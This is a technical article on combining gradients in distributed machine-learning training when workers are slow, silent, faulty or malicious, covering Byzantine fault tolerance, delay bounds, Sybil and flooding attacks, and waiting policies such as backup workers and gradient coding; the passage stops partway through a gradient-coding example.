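# Combining gradients from slow, silent and malicious workers in distributed training

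## How distributed training combines gradients, and how slow or faulty workers disrupt it

Distributed training spreads the computation needed to fit a machine-learning model over many machines. Each machine uses a portion of the data to calculate how the model should change. The system combines these proposed changes into one, and the cycle repeats, often for weeks. With a few reliable machines, the system can simply average the proposals. But when training runs on thousands of processors in a data centre, or on phones owned by strangers, some machines will be slow, some will stop responding, and some will send wrong numbers, by accident or on purpose. Combining the proposals under these conditions is a problem in both optimisation theory and security.

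### Gradient descent on one machine and on many

A model is a list of numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector $x$. A loss function $f(x)$ measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla f(x_t)$$

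Here $x_t$ is the model after $t$ updates and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. For example, a model with a single parameter and the loss $f(x) = x^2/2$ has gradient $x$ and its minimum loss at 0. Starting from 8 with a learning rate of 0.5, the parameter moves to 4, then 2, then 1.

Computing an exact gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to work by Robbins and Monro in 1951, instead uses the gradient on a small random sample $\xi$, written $\nabla f(x;\xi)$. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. Using many machines helps because averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the variance by $n$.

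Usually one machine, the server, holds the current model and makes every update. The other machines, the workers, compute gradients on samples of data and send them to the server. Like most researchers in this area, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the server is reliable. They note that standard replication techniques can remove this single point of failure.

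In synchronous training the server sends $x_t$ to all $n$ workers, waits until each has returned a gradient $g_i$ for that same $x_t$, and applies the mean:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Each round waits for every worker, so it lasts as long as the slowest one takes. Maranjyan (2025) points out in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* that if that worker is far slower than the others, almost all the benefit of having many workers disappears. Overheating and network trouble produce stragglers (workers much slower than the rest) even in a cluster of identical machines.

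Asynchronous training removes the wait. The server updates the model the moment any gradient arrives, sends the new model back to that worker alone, and carries on:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla f(x_{t-\delta_t};\xi)$$

The number $\delta_t$ is the delay, or staleness, of the gradient: how many updates the server made between the worker's receipt of the model and the arrival of its gradient. A fresh gradient has delay 0. (Conventions differ. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, count from 1, so their figures need one subtracted.)

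Suppose worker A takes 2 seconds to compute a gradient, B takes 5 and C takes 7. Messages take no time, and all three workers start from $x_0 = 8$ with the loss and learning rate from the example above. There is no sampling noise, so each worker sends back the value of $x$ it received.

| Time (s) | Worker | Model the worker used | Model on the server | Delay | Gradient sent | Model after update |
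|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | $x_0 = 8$ | $x_0 = 8$ | 0 | 8 | $x_1 = 4$ |
| 4 | A | $x_1 = 4$ | $x_1 = 4$ | 0 | 4 | $x_2 = 2$ |
| 5 | B | $x_0 = 8$ | $x_2 = 2$ | 2 | 8 | $x_3 = -2$ |
| 6 | A | $x_2 = 2$ | $x_3 = -2$ | 1 | 2 | $x_4 = -3$ |
| 7 | C | $x_0 = 8$ | $x_4 = -3$ | 4 | 8 | $x_5 = -7$ |
| 8 | A | $x_4 = -3$ | $x_5 = -7$ | 1 | -3 | $x_6 = -5.5$ |

The asynchronous server makes six updates in eight seconds. A synchronous server would have made one, at the seventh second, leaving A idle for five seconds and B for two. But that one update would have brought the model to 4, which is nearer the minimum than the -5.5 that asynchronous training reached, because the old gradients from B and C pushed the model past the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, asynchronous training does better. The same six arrivals bring the model steadily down to about 3.7, while the synchronous server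 only reaches 7.2. Whether delay does harm therefore depends on how far the model moves while a worker is computing. Every worker in this example is honest, meaning that it follows the protocol, even if slowly.

### Byzantine workers

A Byzantine worker may send anything, or nothing, and may coordinate with other Byzantine workers. The name comes from an allegory that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982, in which generals besieging a city must agree on a plan while traitors among them send different messages to different colleagues. The classical solutions ensure that all the working machines end up with the same value. That isn't enough for training, because a gradient can reach every machine intact and still be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found two ways to apply these solutions to training, but both have drawbacks. In the first, every machine repeats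 the heavy computation on the same data, which defeats the purpose of distributing it. In the second, the machines agree on an update that none of them can check.

Distributed-systems engineers also recognise milder faults. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) lists crashes, in which a machine loses its internal state; omissions, in which it fails to respond to some inputs; and timing faults, in which it responds too early or too late. The Byzantine fault is the general case that includes all of these.

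Many Byzantine faults involve no malice. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, list crashes, software bugs, corrupt data and an out-of-date copy of the model alongside attackers who exploit a security flaw. Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, add bit flips, in memory or in transit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, flipping only the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into $2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

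Hardware sometimes returns a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites operators' reports that it disrupted Google's Gemini training roughly every one to two weeks and Meta's training six times in a 54-day run. The usual cause is a latent defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long stress, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), so a machine that works correctly at the start of a run may not continue to do so.

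Altenbernd and colleagues also injected such faults deliberately, flipping chosen bits inside the matrix multiplications of a 60-million-parameter language model on one processor. Flips in the exponent raised the loss or produced not-a-number (NaN) values, while flips in the sign bit or the fraction had no noticeable effect. In some runs the norm of the gradient, normally about 2, reached values between $10^2$ and $10^{19}$, but only when the fault struck the backward pass, the part of the computation that produces gradients. They injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so the experiment shows what a fault can do but gives little evidence of how often such damage would occur in practice. The initial size of a disturbance is also a poor guide to the damage it causes. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training proceeds, while others bias later updates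 and have a lasting effect.

The server receives only a vector from each worker, and a vector from a broken chip may look no different from one that an attacker designed. This is why it makes sense to assume the worst. A defence that holds against workers that collude and send arbitrary vectors also holds against accidents, as long as no more workers are faulty than the defence allows for.

### Why averaging fails

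Suppose ten workers compute a gradient whose true value is 1. If nine send 1 and the tenth sends -19, the mean is -1, and the server takes a step of the right length in the opposite direction. Adding honest workers does not help much, because one worker out of $n$ can reverse the step by sending $-(2n-1)$, which is -1999 for a thousand workers. A silent worker does less harm in this setting. Blanchard and colleagues have the server treat a missing vector as zero, so nine 1s and one zero average 0.9, which gives a slightly short step in the right direction.

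Nor would a cleverer choice of weights rescue the mean. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear combination of the workers' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Let the server compute

$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

with any fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and let $U$ be whatever vector the attacker would like the server to use. If worker $n$ is the Byzantine one, it sends

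$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$, the second term cancels every honest contribution and only $U$ remains, which completes the proof. The -19 above follows from the formula because, with weights of 1/10 and a target of -1, the attacker must send $10 \times (-1) - 9$. The server could prevent this by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but only if it already knew which worker was Byzantine.

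In their proof, Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine worker knows what all the others sent, which it needs to make the result exactly $U$. Without that knowledge, it can still move the mean a long way, as when a worker blindly sends -1900 and shifts the mean to about -189. The survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) observes that the distortion lasts only a few passes over the data once the attack ends, and that a large pool of participants with careful selection softens the long-term effect. This is some reassurance about a temporary fault, but very little about a worker that sends a bad vector in every round.

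The theorem rules out only linear aggregation rules. The median of the same ten numbers is 1, and it is one of the robust aggregation rules, functions whose error stays bounded as long as only a limited share of their inputs is arbitrary.

### Why delay and faults are harder together

It is not easy to combine asynchronous updates, which deal with stragglers, with a robust rule, which deals with Byzantine workers.

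In the earlier example, the server held the model at -3 when C's gradient arrived at the seventh second. The true gradient there is -3, but C sent 8, which has the wrong sign and is more than twice the size. A server screening for attacks would have good reason to reject it, even though C was only slow. Damaskinos and colleagues faced this problem with Kardam, the first asynchronous SGD algorithm designed to cope with Byzantine workers. Kardam's filter rejects a gradient that has changed suspiciously fast relative to the movement of the model, and they concede that it will also catch honest workers that are merely faster or slower than the rest. They write on their conference poster that "Asynchrony can be viewed as Byzantine behavior". Delays can also make real faults harder to detect. Dahan and Levy (2025) observe in *Weight for Robustness* that stale gradients are biased estimates of the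 current gradient, and that this bias obscures the disruption faults cause.

In the example, the server could have corrected C's gradient. The gradient of $x^2/2$ changes by 1 for every unit that $x$ moves, and the model had moved from 8 to -3 while C was computing. Subtracting 11 from C's gradient of 8 gives -3, the correct gradient. But this correction uses the curvature of the loss, which for a model with $d$ parameters is a $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives. For a billion parameters, the matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries. Damaskinos and colleagues reject the approach for this reason.

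The other obstacle is that asynchronous gradients arrive one at a time, and a median needs several. In a synchronous round the server can compare ten gradients and see that one is odd, but in asynchronous training, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) put it in *Zeno++*, "there is nothing to compare to or aggregate". Collecting the last ten arrivals does not solve this by itself, because all ten may have come from the same worker. In the table above, A supplied four of the six gradients simply by being fast, and a Byzantine worker can deliberately send far more often than that, an attack known as flooding. Some designs have the server fill in the missing gradients. On each arrival, the server in *SecureAFL* (2026) estimates what the other workers would have sent and aggregates the new gradient with those estimates. Estimates of a malicious worker's updates are themselves malicious, so the server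 still needs a robust rule to combine them. Waiting for several real gradients is simpler, but it loses some of the speed that was the reason for training asynchronously.

### When honest workers disagree

So far all honest workers have drawn on the same data, which is realistic in a data centre, where the operator can shuffle the data before handing it out. In federated learning, however, phones or hospitals train a shared model without giving up their records. One phone may hold messages in Finnish and another in Portuguese, so their true gradients differ even without delays or faults. This is called data heterogeneity. The standard guarantee for robust methods, which Otsuka and colleagues restate, allows an error that grows with the spread among honest gradients, so a modest spread causes only a modest error. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) therefore overstates the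 problem when it says that robust methods based on the distance between updates fail under heterogeneity. A more serious problem than lost accuracy is that an honest worker with unusual data can send the same gradient as an attacker. When workers hold different data, the usual objective is the average of their individual losses, $f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(x)$. Suppose the tenth worker, which sent -19, was honest and its data are that unusual. Then the correct gradient is the mean, -1, and using the median, 1, moves the model in the wrong direction. No rule that uses only the ten numbers can distinguish this case from the attack.

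## Deciding which delays and faults the system must survive

A server cannot always tell an attacker from an honest worker with unusual data, so every method for combining gradients relies on assumptions about the system that produced them. These assumptions cover how late a message can arrive, how much of the traffic comes from Byzantine workers, whether one machine can pose as several, what an attacker can see, and whether the server is trustworthy. An engineer should decide which assumptions hold for the system before choosing an aggregation rule, because a proof that the rule works does not apply to a system that violates the proof's assumptions.

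### How late a message can be

In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time $\Delta$. In an asynchronous network, every message eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it takes. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) gives both definitions. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* describes a case in between, where a limit exists but is not known in advance. This is probably the closest of the three to an ordinary data centre, but designers still can't use an unknown limit to decide how long the server should wait.

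Asynchronous training is a choice the operator makes, and it is different from an asynchronous network. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) presents ByzSGD, an algorithm that tolerates an asynchronous network but uses only gradients computed for the current step in each update. Conversely, a server can train asynchronously even when every message arrives within milliseconds.

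A limit in seconds also does not limit delay in model updates. Suppose the limit is 10 seconds and an honest worker takes all of it to reply. If another worker sends 100 gradients a second and the server applies them all, the honest gradient is 1,000 updates old when it arrives. Otsuka and colleagues criticise earlier theory because a Byzantine worker can break the assumed limit on delay by sending faster. Dahan and Levy, for instance, assume that no worker's delay exceeds a fixed multiple $K$ of that worker's shortest delay. They also assume that delays are independent of the data, which would be false if long documents took longer to process than short ones.

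### Why the server cannot wait for everyone

Suppose nine of ten workers have replied and the tenth has been silent for an hour. It may have crashed, or its gradient may be about to arrive. On an asynchronous network, the server has received the same messages in both cases, so it has to make the same decision. If it waits, it may wait forever. Melnyk concludes that a machine can wait for at most $n-f$ messages in a round, where $n$ is the number of workers and $f$ the number that may be Byzantine. In practice, the designer chooses $f$ as an upper limit, since nobody knows the true number.

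With $n=10$ and $f=3$, the server can safely wait for only seven replies. The three missing workers may all be honest and slow, in which case all three Byzantine workers are among the seven and only four replies are honest. Four against three is still a majority. With nine workers the server could wait for six, of which three might be Byzantine, and the majority would be gone. In general, $n-f$ replies include at least $n-2f$ honest ones, and these outnumber the Byzantine replies only if

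$$n-2f > f, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > 3f.$$

On a synchronous network, every honest reply arrives within a known time $\Delta$, so the server can wait that long and have them all. At least $n-f$ replies are then honest and at most $f$ are Byzantine, so $n>2f$ is enough for an honest majority. With 25 workers, a known time limit raises the number of Byzantine workers the server can outvote from 8 to 12. But if the engineer sets the deadline too short, each honest worker that misses it counts toward the $f$ faults the system can tolerate.

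The choice of $f$ also affects speed. On an asynchronous network, ByzSGD waits for only $n-f$ replies, so a smaller $f$ makes it wait for more, and El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues report that this slows training. Assuming fewer faults therefore makes the system more vulnerable to stragglers. Otsuka and colleagues' THROTTLE, which shrinks the weight of repeated updates from one worker, is even more vulnerable. It ends a round only when every worker has reported, so one silent worker can hold the round open indefinitely.

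The threshold of one third is older than distributed machine learning. In *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, Bracha and Toueg proved that processes agreeing on a value over an asynchronous network need $\lceil(2n+1)/3\rceil$ correct processes if the others may send false messages, but only $\lceil(n+1)/2\rceil$ if the others can only stop. With ten processes, seven must be correct in the first case and six in the second. Ruling out false messages helps much more in training with a trusted server, because the server can then trust every gradient it receives. If the workers share the same data, training can continue with only one worker left.

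### Counting workers or counting updates

The argument above counts each worker once. In asynchronous training, a worker in effect counts once for every gradient it finishes. Dahan and Levy therefore argue that the share of Byzantine updates is a more natural measure than the share of Byzantine workers.

Take 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and let each Byzantine worker send $k$ times as often as an honest one. The Byzantine share of updates is

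$$\frac{5k}{5k+20}.$$

| Speed of each Byzantine worker relative to an honest one ($k$) | Byzantine share of workers | Byzantine share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 71% |
| 100 | 20% | 96% |

At $k=4$, a fifth of the workers supply half the updates. This is flooding, and it is easy because a Byzantine worker can skip the slow gradient computation and send made-up numbers.

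Byzantine workers can also make up a larger share of the workers than of the updates. If 15 of the 25 workers were Byzantine but each sent updates a quarter as often as an honest worker, they would supply 27% of the updates. A limit on the share of Byzantine workers would rule this system out even though a limit on their share of updates would allow it.

Dahan and Levy assume that after every update $t$, the number of Byzantine updates so far is at most $\lambda t$, for some $\lambda$ below 1/2. The server cannot check this directly, because it can count each worker's updates but does not know which workers are Byzantine. An attacker can exceed the limit just by sending updates faster, whereas exceeding a limit on the number of Byzantine workers would require taking over another machine. The assumption is therefore safe only if something enforces it, such as a cap on how often the server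 accepts updates from each worker. Such a cap also discards work from fast honest workers.

### When one Byzantine worker is enough

Damaskinos and colleagues call a training scheme Byzantine-resilient if the gradient of the loss at the server's model converges to zero with probability 1, whatever up to $f$ Byzantine workers do. They proved that a scheme cannot be Byzantine-resilient, even with $f=1$, if honest workers' delays have no limit and the scheme allows flooding by accepting any number of gradients in a row from one worker.

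The proof assumes that the Byzantine worker is faster than all the others. Honest workers' delays have no limit, so every honest gradient may still be on its way while the Byzantine worker sends one gradient after another. The scheme accepts any number of these in a row, so all its updates come from the Byzantine worker, which can push the model in any direction and keep it from converging.

A filter cannot detect this attack if the server has received gradients only from the Byzantine worker. In the earlier example, the loss is $x^2/2$, with its minimum at 0, and we now use a starting point of 8 and a learning rate of 0.5. The true gradient is $x$, but the Byzantine worker sends $x-10$. Its first three gradients are -2, -1 and -0.5, which move the model to 9, 9.5 and 9.75. An honest worker would have sent the same gradients if the loss had been $(x-10)^2/2$. The server cannot tell which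 loss is the real one, so if it converges to 10 when the worker is honest, it also converges to 10 when the worker is Byzantine. The server could wait for a gradient from another worker before continuing, but it would then be limiting successive gradients from one worker, which the theorem assumes it does not do.

The example also assumes that the server learns about the loss only from the workers. A server with trusted data could compute the gradient at 9 itself, find that it is 9 rather than the -1 the worker sent, and reject the update. Zeno++ and a similar method called AFLGuard rely on trusted data, which Dahan and Levy consider a practical drawback.

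Removing either of the theorem's two conditions blocks this proof but does not by itself make a system safe. For example, if there are 20 honest workers and no honest gradient can be more than 1,000 updates old, each honest worker contributes at least once in roughly every 1,000 updates. The attacker can still supply about 98% of the total. Dahan and Levy assume limits on both delay and the share of Byzantine updates. Damaskinos and colleagues leave delay unlimited, but Kardam filters successive gradients to guarantee an honest majority in any $2f+1$ consecutive accepted gradients. This filter forces training to stop whenever too few honest workers are reporting.

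The theorem resembles a 1985 result by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* proves that every protocol for getting asynchronous processes to agree on a single binary value may run forever, even if only one process is faulty. Damaskinos and colleagues offer a second proof of their theorem by remarking that an unrestricted Byzantine-resilient training scheme could be used to build asynchronous Byzantine consensus, which is known to be impossible.

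The connection is looser than the remark suggests, so the direct proof is safer to rely on. Consensus requires several machines to reach exactly the same value, whereas a trusted server does not have to match any other machine and only needs to get close to a minimum. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Kardam, later argued that Byzantine training is easier than consensus. The harmful faults also differ. The 1985 result requires only one process to stop, but when a worker stops, an asynchronous server loses only that worker's gradients.

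### Whether one machine can pose as several

Every limit on workers depends on the server's ability to count them. In a Sybil attack, one machine using 20 false names can send as many gradients as 20 honest workers. It sends no faster under each name than an honest worker does, so a cap on each name does not stop it. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions.

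A system that uses robust aggregation still needs to check identities. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested several defences on hospitals training a shared model while an attacker added false participants. All three robust rules failed when false identities made up 50% or 60% of participants. When a rule output the attacker's vector, the model's AUC averaged about 0.42, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Another defence gave no weight to participants whose past updates were too similar to each other. It kept the AUC at about 0.89 even with 60% false identities, as long as they all sent the same update. But when each false participant added its own random noise, their updates became less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which share the same clinical signal, so the similarity test flagged the honest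 hospitals instead.

*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) assumes arbitrary delays and authenticated channels, which it notes ordinary internet security already provides. Authentication can show that two messages came from the same account, but somebody must check who joins to show that two accounts belong to different people. In a private data centre, the operator has already done this. In an open network, the assumption that different accounts belong to different people may be the hardest to satisfy, and without it the limits on workers and on updates are meaningless.

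### What the attacker can see and control

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues describe their attacker as omniscient but not omnipotent. It sees all the training data and every message on the network, but it can act only by making the machines it controls send arbitrary messages or stay silent. Damaskinos and colleagues likewise assume that Byzantine workers can see the other workers' gradients and collude.

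Secrecy is a weak protection here, although assuming a less informed attacker would make defence easier. The server sends the model to every worker, so a Byzantine worker with data like everyone else's can compute roughly what the honest workers will send. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) also gives the attacker some control over the network, allowing it to delay honest messages, though not all of them forever.

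### Whether honest workers share the same data

If all workers draw on one data distribution, their gradients for the same model differ only by sampling noise, which larger samples reduce. Dahan and Levy, Otsuka and colleagues, and the designers of ByzSGD all make this assumption. Without it, some error may remain however long training runs. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* measures the disagreement by $K$, here the largest distance between two honest workers' true gradients at the same model. With $h=n-f$ honest workers on an asynchronous network, no algorithm can guarantee a final gradient smaller than

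$$\frac{2f}{h}\,K.$$

The ten-worker example shows where this comes from. Suppose six of the seven honest workers send 1 and the seventh sends 0, so the honest average is 6/7. The three Byzantine workers send 0, and three of the honest 1s are late, so the server has four 0s and three 1s. It would have the same values if the three 1s were Byzantine and every honest worker had sent 0, in which case 0 would be the only correct answer. The server therefore has to answer 0, and its error is 6/7 of the distance between the honest values, which equals $2f/h$.

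On a synchronous network the lower limit falls to $f/h$, or 3/7 in this example. So when workers' data differ, a reliable deadline halves the smallest error any method could guarantee, as well as raising the number of Byzantine workers the server can outvote. These limits apply even if the server is trusted.

### Training without a trusted server

A group of hospitals may have no member that the others would trust to run the server. One solution is to run several servers and tolerate some of them being Byzantine. Classical replication keeps the servers' copies of the model identical by making the servers agree on the order of every update, which would require repeatedly exchanging vectors that can be hundreds of megabytes. ByzSGD lets the copies differ and periodically brings them closer together by taking the median of each parameter.

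On an asynchronous network, ByzSGD needs at least $3f+1$ workers to tolerate $f$ Byzantine workers, and at least $3f+2$ servers to tolerate $f$ Byzantine servers. Tolerating one Byzantine worker and one Byzantine server therefore takes four workers and five servers. On a synchronous network, it takes three workers and still five servers. In image-classification tests without an attack, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues found that the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% more time than ordinary training to reach 60% accuracy.

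*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* removes the servers altogether. Each machine keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges vectors with the others, which allows a Byzantine machine to send different vectors to different recipients. The paper proves that no algorithm can work on an asynchronous network when $n\le 3f$, and gives two that work above certain thresholds:

| Algorithm | Machines needed, asynchronous network | Machines needed, synchronous network | Slowdown compared with plain averaging |
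|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging: average the group of vectors that lie closest together | $6f+1$ | $4f+1$ | At most 1.7 times with shared data, almost 3 times with differing data |
| Reliable broadcast with trimmed mean: ensure that each sender gives everyone the same vector, then drop the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter | $3f+1$ | $2f+1$ | More than 10 times |

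To tolerate three Byzantine machines on an asynchronous network, the first algorithm needs 19 machines and the second needs 10. Ten is also the minimum with a trusted server, so removing the server need not require more machines. It does require more communication, and the second algorithm also has a larger guaranteed error. The measured slowdowns come from unoptimised code that tolerated one Byzantine machine, so they are only a rough guide.

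A stricter guarantee can require an impractical number of machines. Melnyk studies protocols whose output must lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, meaning it must be a weighted average of them. For vectors with $d$ entries, this requires more than $(d+2)f$ machines on an asynchronous network. A model with a billion parameters would need over a billion machines to tolerate a single Byzantine machine. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that the output be close to the honest average.

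Flooding is also a problem when machines send updates directly to one another, because an honest machine cannot control who sends to it. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) has each machine request models from others instead. A Byzantine machine can then delay training by answering late. This cannot happen on a synchronous network, but the paper leaves the problem open for asynchronous networks, where honest machines may be just as slow.

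### Which methods need which assumptions

| Assumption | What it makes possible | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Every message arrives within a known time | The server can treat silence as a fault, and $2f+1$ workers can be enough | ByzSGD, synchronous version |
| Each worker's delay stays within a fixed multiple of its shortest delay | Old gradients cause a limited error | Dahan and Levy's weighted aggregation |
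| Fewer than a third of workers are Byzantine | Honest replies form a majority even when $f$ workers are missing | Kardam; ByzSGD, asynchronous version |
| Fewer than half of updates are Byzantine at every step | Fast attackers cannot dominate training | Dahan and Levy's weighted aggregation |
| Every worker eventually reports | Each round can end | THROTTLE |
| One machine cannot pose as several | Limits on workers and their updates have meaning | All methods in this table except those that check each gradient against trusted data |
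| The server is honest | One machine can decide every update | Kardam, THROTTLE, Dahan and Levy's weighted aggregation |
| Honest workers share one data distribution | Honest gradients for the same model differ only by noise | Kardam, THROTTLE, ByzSGD, Dahan and Levy's weighted aggregation |
| The server holds trusted data | The server can check a gradient that arrives alone | Zeno++, AFLGuard |

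## Choosing how long to wait for workers

Once an engineer has decided which faults the system must tolerate, the next decision is when the server should stop waiting and update the model. A longer wait brings in more gradients, so each update is less noisy, but it leaves the fast workers idle. With $n$ workers, the main policies are:

| Policy | When the server updates the model | Time | Noise in each update | Wasted work |
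|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all | After all $n$ replies | The slowest worker sets the length of every round | Lowest | None, but fast workers sit idle |
| Backup workers | After the first $n-b$ replies | The slowest $b$ workers no longer matter | Slightly higher | Up to $b$ gradients a round |
| Over-selection | After the first $m$ replies, having invited more than $m$ workers | The slowest invited workers no longer matter | Depends on $m$ | The late workers' gradients |
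| Quorum | At a deadline, if at least $q$ workers have replied | Never longer than the deadline | Varies from round to round | Late gradients, or the whole round if fewer than $q$ reply |
| Update on every arrival | After each reply | No waiting | Highest, and gradients may be out of date | None |

### How much time the slowest workers cost

Suppose each of 100 workers computes for 1 second and then meets a random delay, perhaps from network traffic, that averages 1 second and follows an exponential distribution. Under this distribution, a worker that is already five seconds late is no closer to finishing than one whose delay has just begun. While $i$ workers remain unfinished, the next one finishes after $1/i$ seconds on average, so the expected time until $k$ of the $n$ workers have replied is

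$$E[T_k] = 1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-k+1}.$$

Waiting for the first 50 replies adds only 0.69 seconds to the one second of computing. Waiting for the last four adds $\frac14+\frac13+\frac12+1 = 2.08$ seconds, nearly half of it for the last worker.

| Replies the server waits for | Expected round time (s) | Gradients used per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.19 | 16.2 |
| 96 | 4.10 | 23.4 |
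| 90 | 3.26 | 27.6 |
| 70 | 2.19 | 31.9 |
| 50 | 1.69 | 29.6 |

The average worker needs 2 seconds, but a round that waits for all 100 workers takes more than 6. Dropping the last four replies shortens the round by a third and loses 4% of the gradients. The server uses the most gradients per second when it waits for around 70 replies. With fewer, the loss of gradients outweighs the time saved. These figures assume that late workers abandon their work and start the next round with the others. A server that updated on every arrival would use 50 gradients a second, though many would be out of date.

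Dropping a few replies saves much more time when workers stall rarely but for long periods. If a worker normally takes 1.5 seconds but has a 1% chance of stalling for 30, then at least one of 100 workers stalls in 63% of rounds, and the average round lasts 19.6 seconds. If the server waits for only 96 replies, stalls delay it only when five or more workers stall in the same round. That happens in about 0.3% of rounds, and the average falls to 1.6 seconds. These figures assume that workers stall independently. A failed network switch can delay twenty machines together, and dropping four replies would not prevent that delay.

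### Backup workers

Real clusters can look more like the second example. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017) timed the arrival of gradients from 100 GPUs training an image classifier. The 98th gradient arrived within 2 seconds in 80% of rounds, but the last one arrived within that time in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds.

Their remedy was to run $b$ more workers than the server needs. Each gradient carries the number of the model version that produced it. The server updates the model as soon as it has $n-b$ gradients for the current version, and it drops the others when they arrive.

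To choose $b$, Chen, Pan and colleagues measured how many updates training needed when the server averaged different numbers of gradients. It needed 137,500 updates with 50 gradients and 76,200 with 100. They multiplied these counts by the average round times and estimated that 100 machines would finish soonest with four backups. In the exponential example it is better to drop about 30, because the delays are spread over all the workers, whereas on the real cluster only the last few were slow. An engineer should therefore measure arrival times before choosing $b$.

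In a comparison on the same task, backup workers gave test accuracy about half a percentage point higher than asynchronous training. Training with backup workers finished 3 hours later with 53 workers, but 6 hours sooner with 106 and 18 hours sooner with 212. Asynchronous training used every gradient but needed more of them at larger scale, which suggests that the out-of-date ones contributed less to training.

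Without a central server, each worker must decide how many of its neighbours to wait for. In *Straggler-Resilient Distributed Machine Learning with Dynamic Backup Workers* (Xiong, Singh and colleagues, 2021), each worker adjusts that number during training.

Backup workers do least harm when a different worker is late each time. *Gradient Coding* (Tandon, Lei and colleagues, 2016) reports that on cheap Amazon cloud machines, a few workers were up to five times slower than the rest and stayed slow for hours. If such workers hold data that no other worker has, the model may never learn from it.

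The policy also favours an attacker, who can reply immediately. An honest majority among the replies requires $n-b > 2f$, by the same count that gave $n>3f$ in the previous section. With 25 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, a server that waits for 20 replies receives at least 12 from honest workers, while one that waits for 8 may receive none from them.

### Over-selection and quorums

Phones may drop out mid-round as well as run slowly. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google trains models on Android phones. Tens of thousands of phones may be available at once, and the server selects a few hundred for each round. On average, 6% to 10% of them drop out because of errors, network failures or a change in status, such as coming off the charger. The server therefore typically invites 130% of the number it needs and ignores the stragglers.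 For a target of 300, it would invite 390 phones and lose 23 to 39, leaving 51 to 67 more than the target. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that the phones that report first tend to have faster processors and less data. A later section covers the harm this can do.

Google's system also has a quorum. If too few phones report before the deadline, the server abandons the round and leaves the model unchanged. A high quorum prevents very noisy updates, but it causes more abandoned rounds, which waste the work of the phones that did report. Bonawitz and colleagues set the deadlines by hand for each group of phones and suggested adjusting them automatically, since up to four times as many phones take part at some hours as at others. Asynchronous training can also use a quorum, as BASGD does by collecting gradients in buffers before each update.

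### Gradient coding: copying work instead of discarding it

If several workers process the same portion of the data, or shard, the server can compute the exact sum of the gradients without some of their replies. The simplest code, from Tandon and colleagues, uses three workers and three shards with gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. Each worker processes two shards and sends one vector. In this example, the gradients are 4, 1 and 3, so the correct sum is 8.

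| Worker | Shards | Message | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | $m_1 = \tfrac12 g_1 + g_2$ | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | $m_2 = g_2 - g_3$ | -2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | $m_3 = \tfrac12 g_1 + g_3$ | 5 |

Any two messages are enough:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{worker 1 missing:}\quad & m_2 + 2m_3 = -2 + 10 = 8\\
\text{worker 2 missing:}\quad & m_1 + m_3 = 3 + 5 = 8\\
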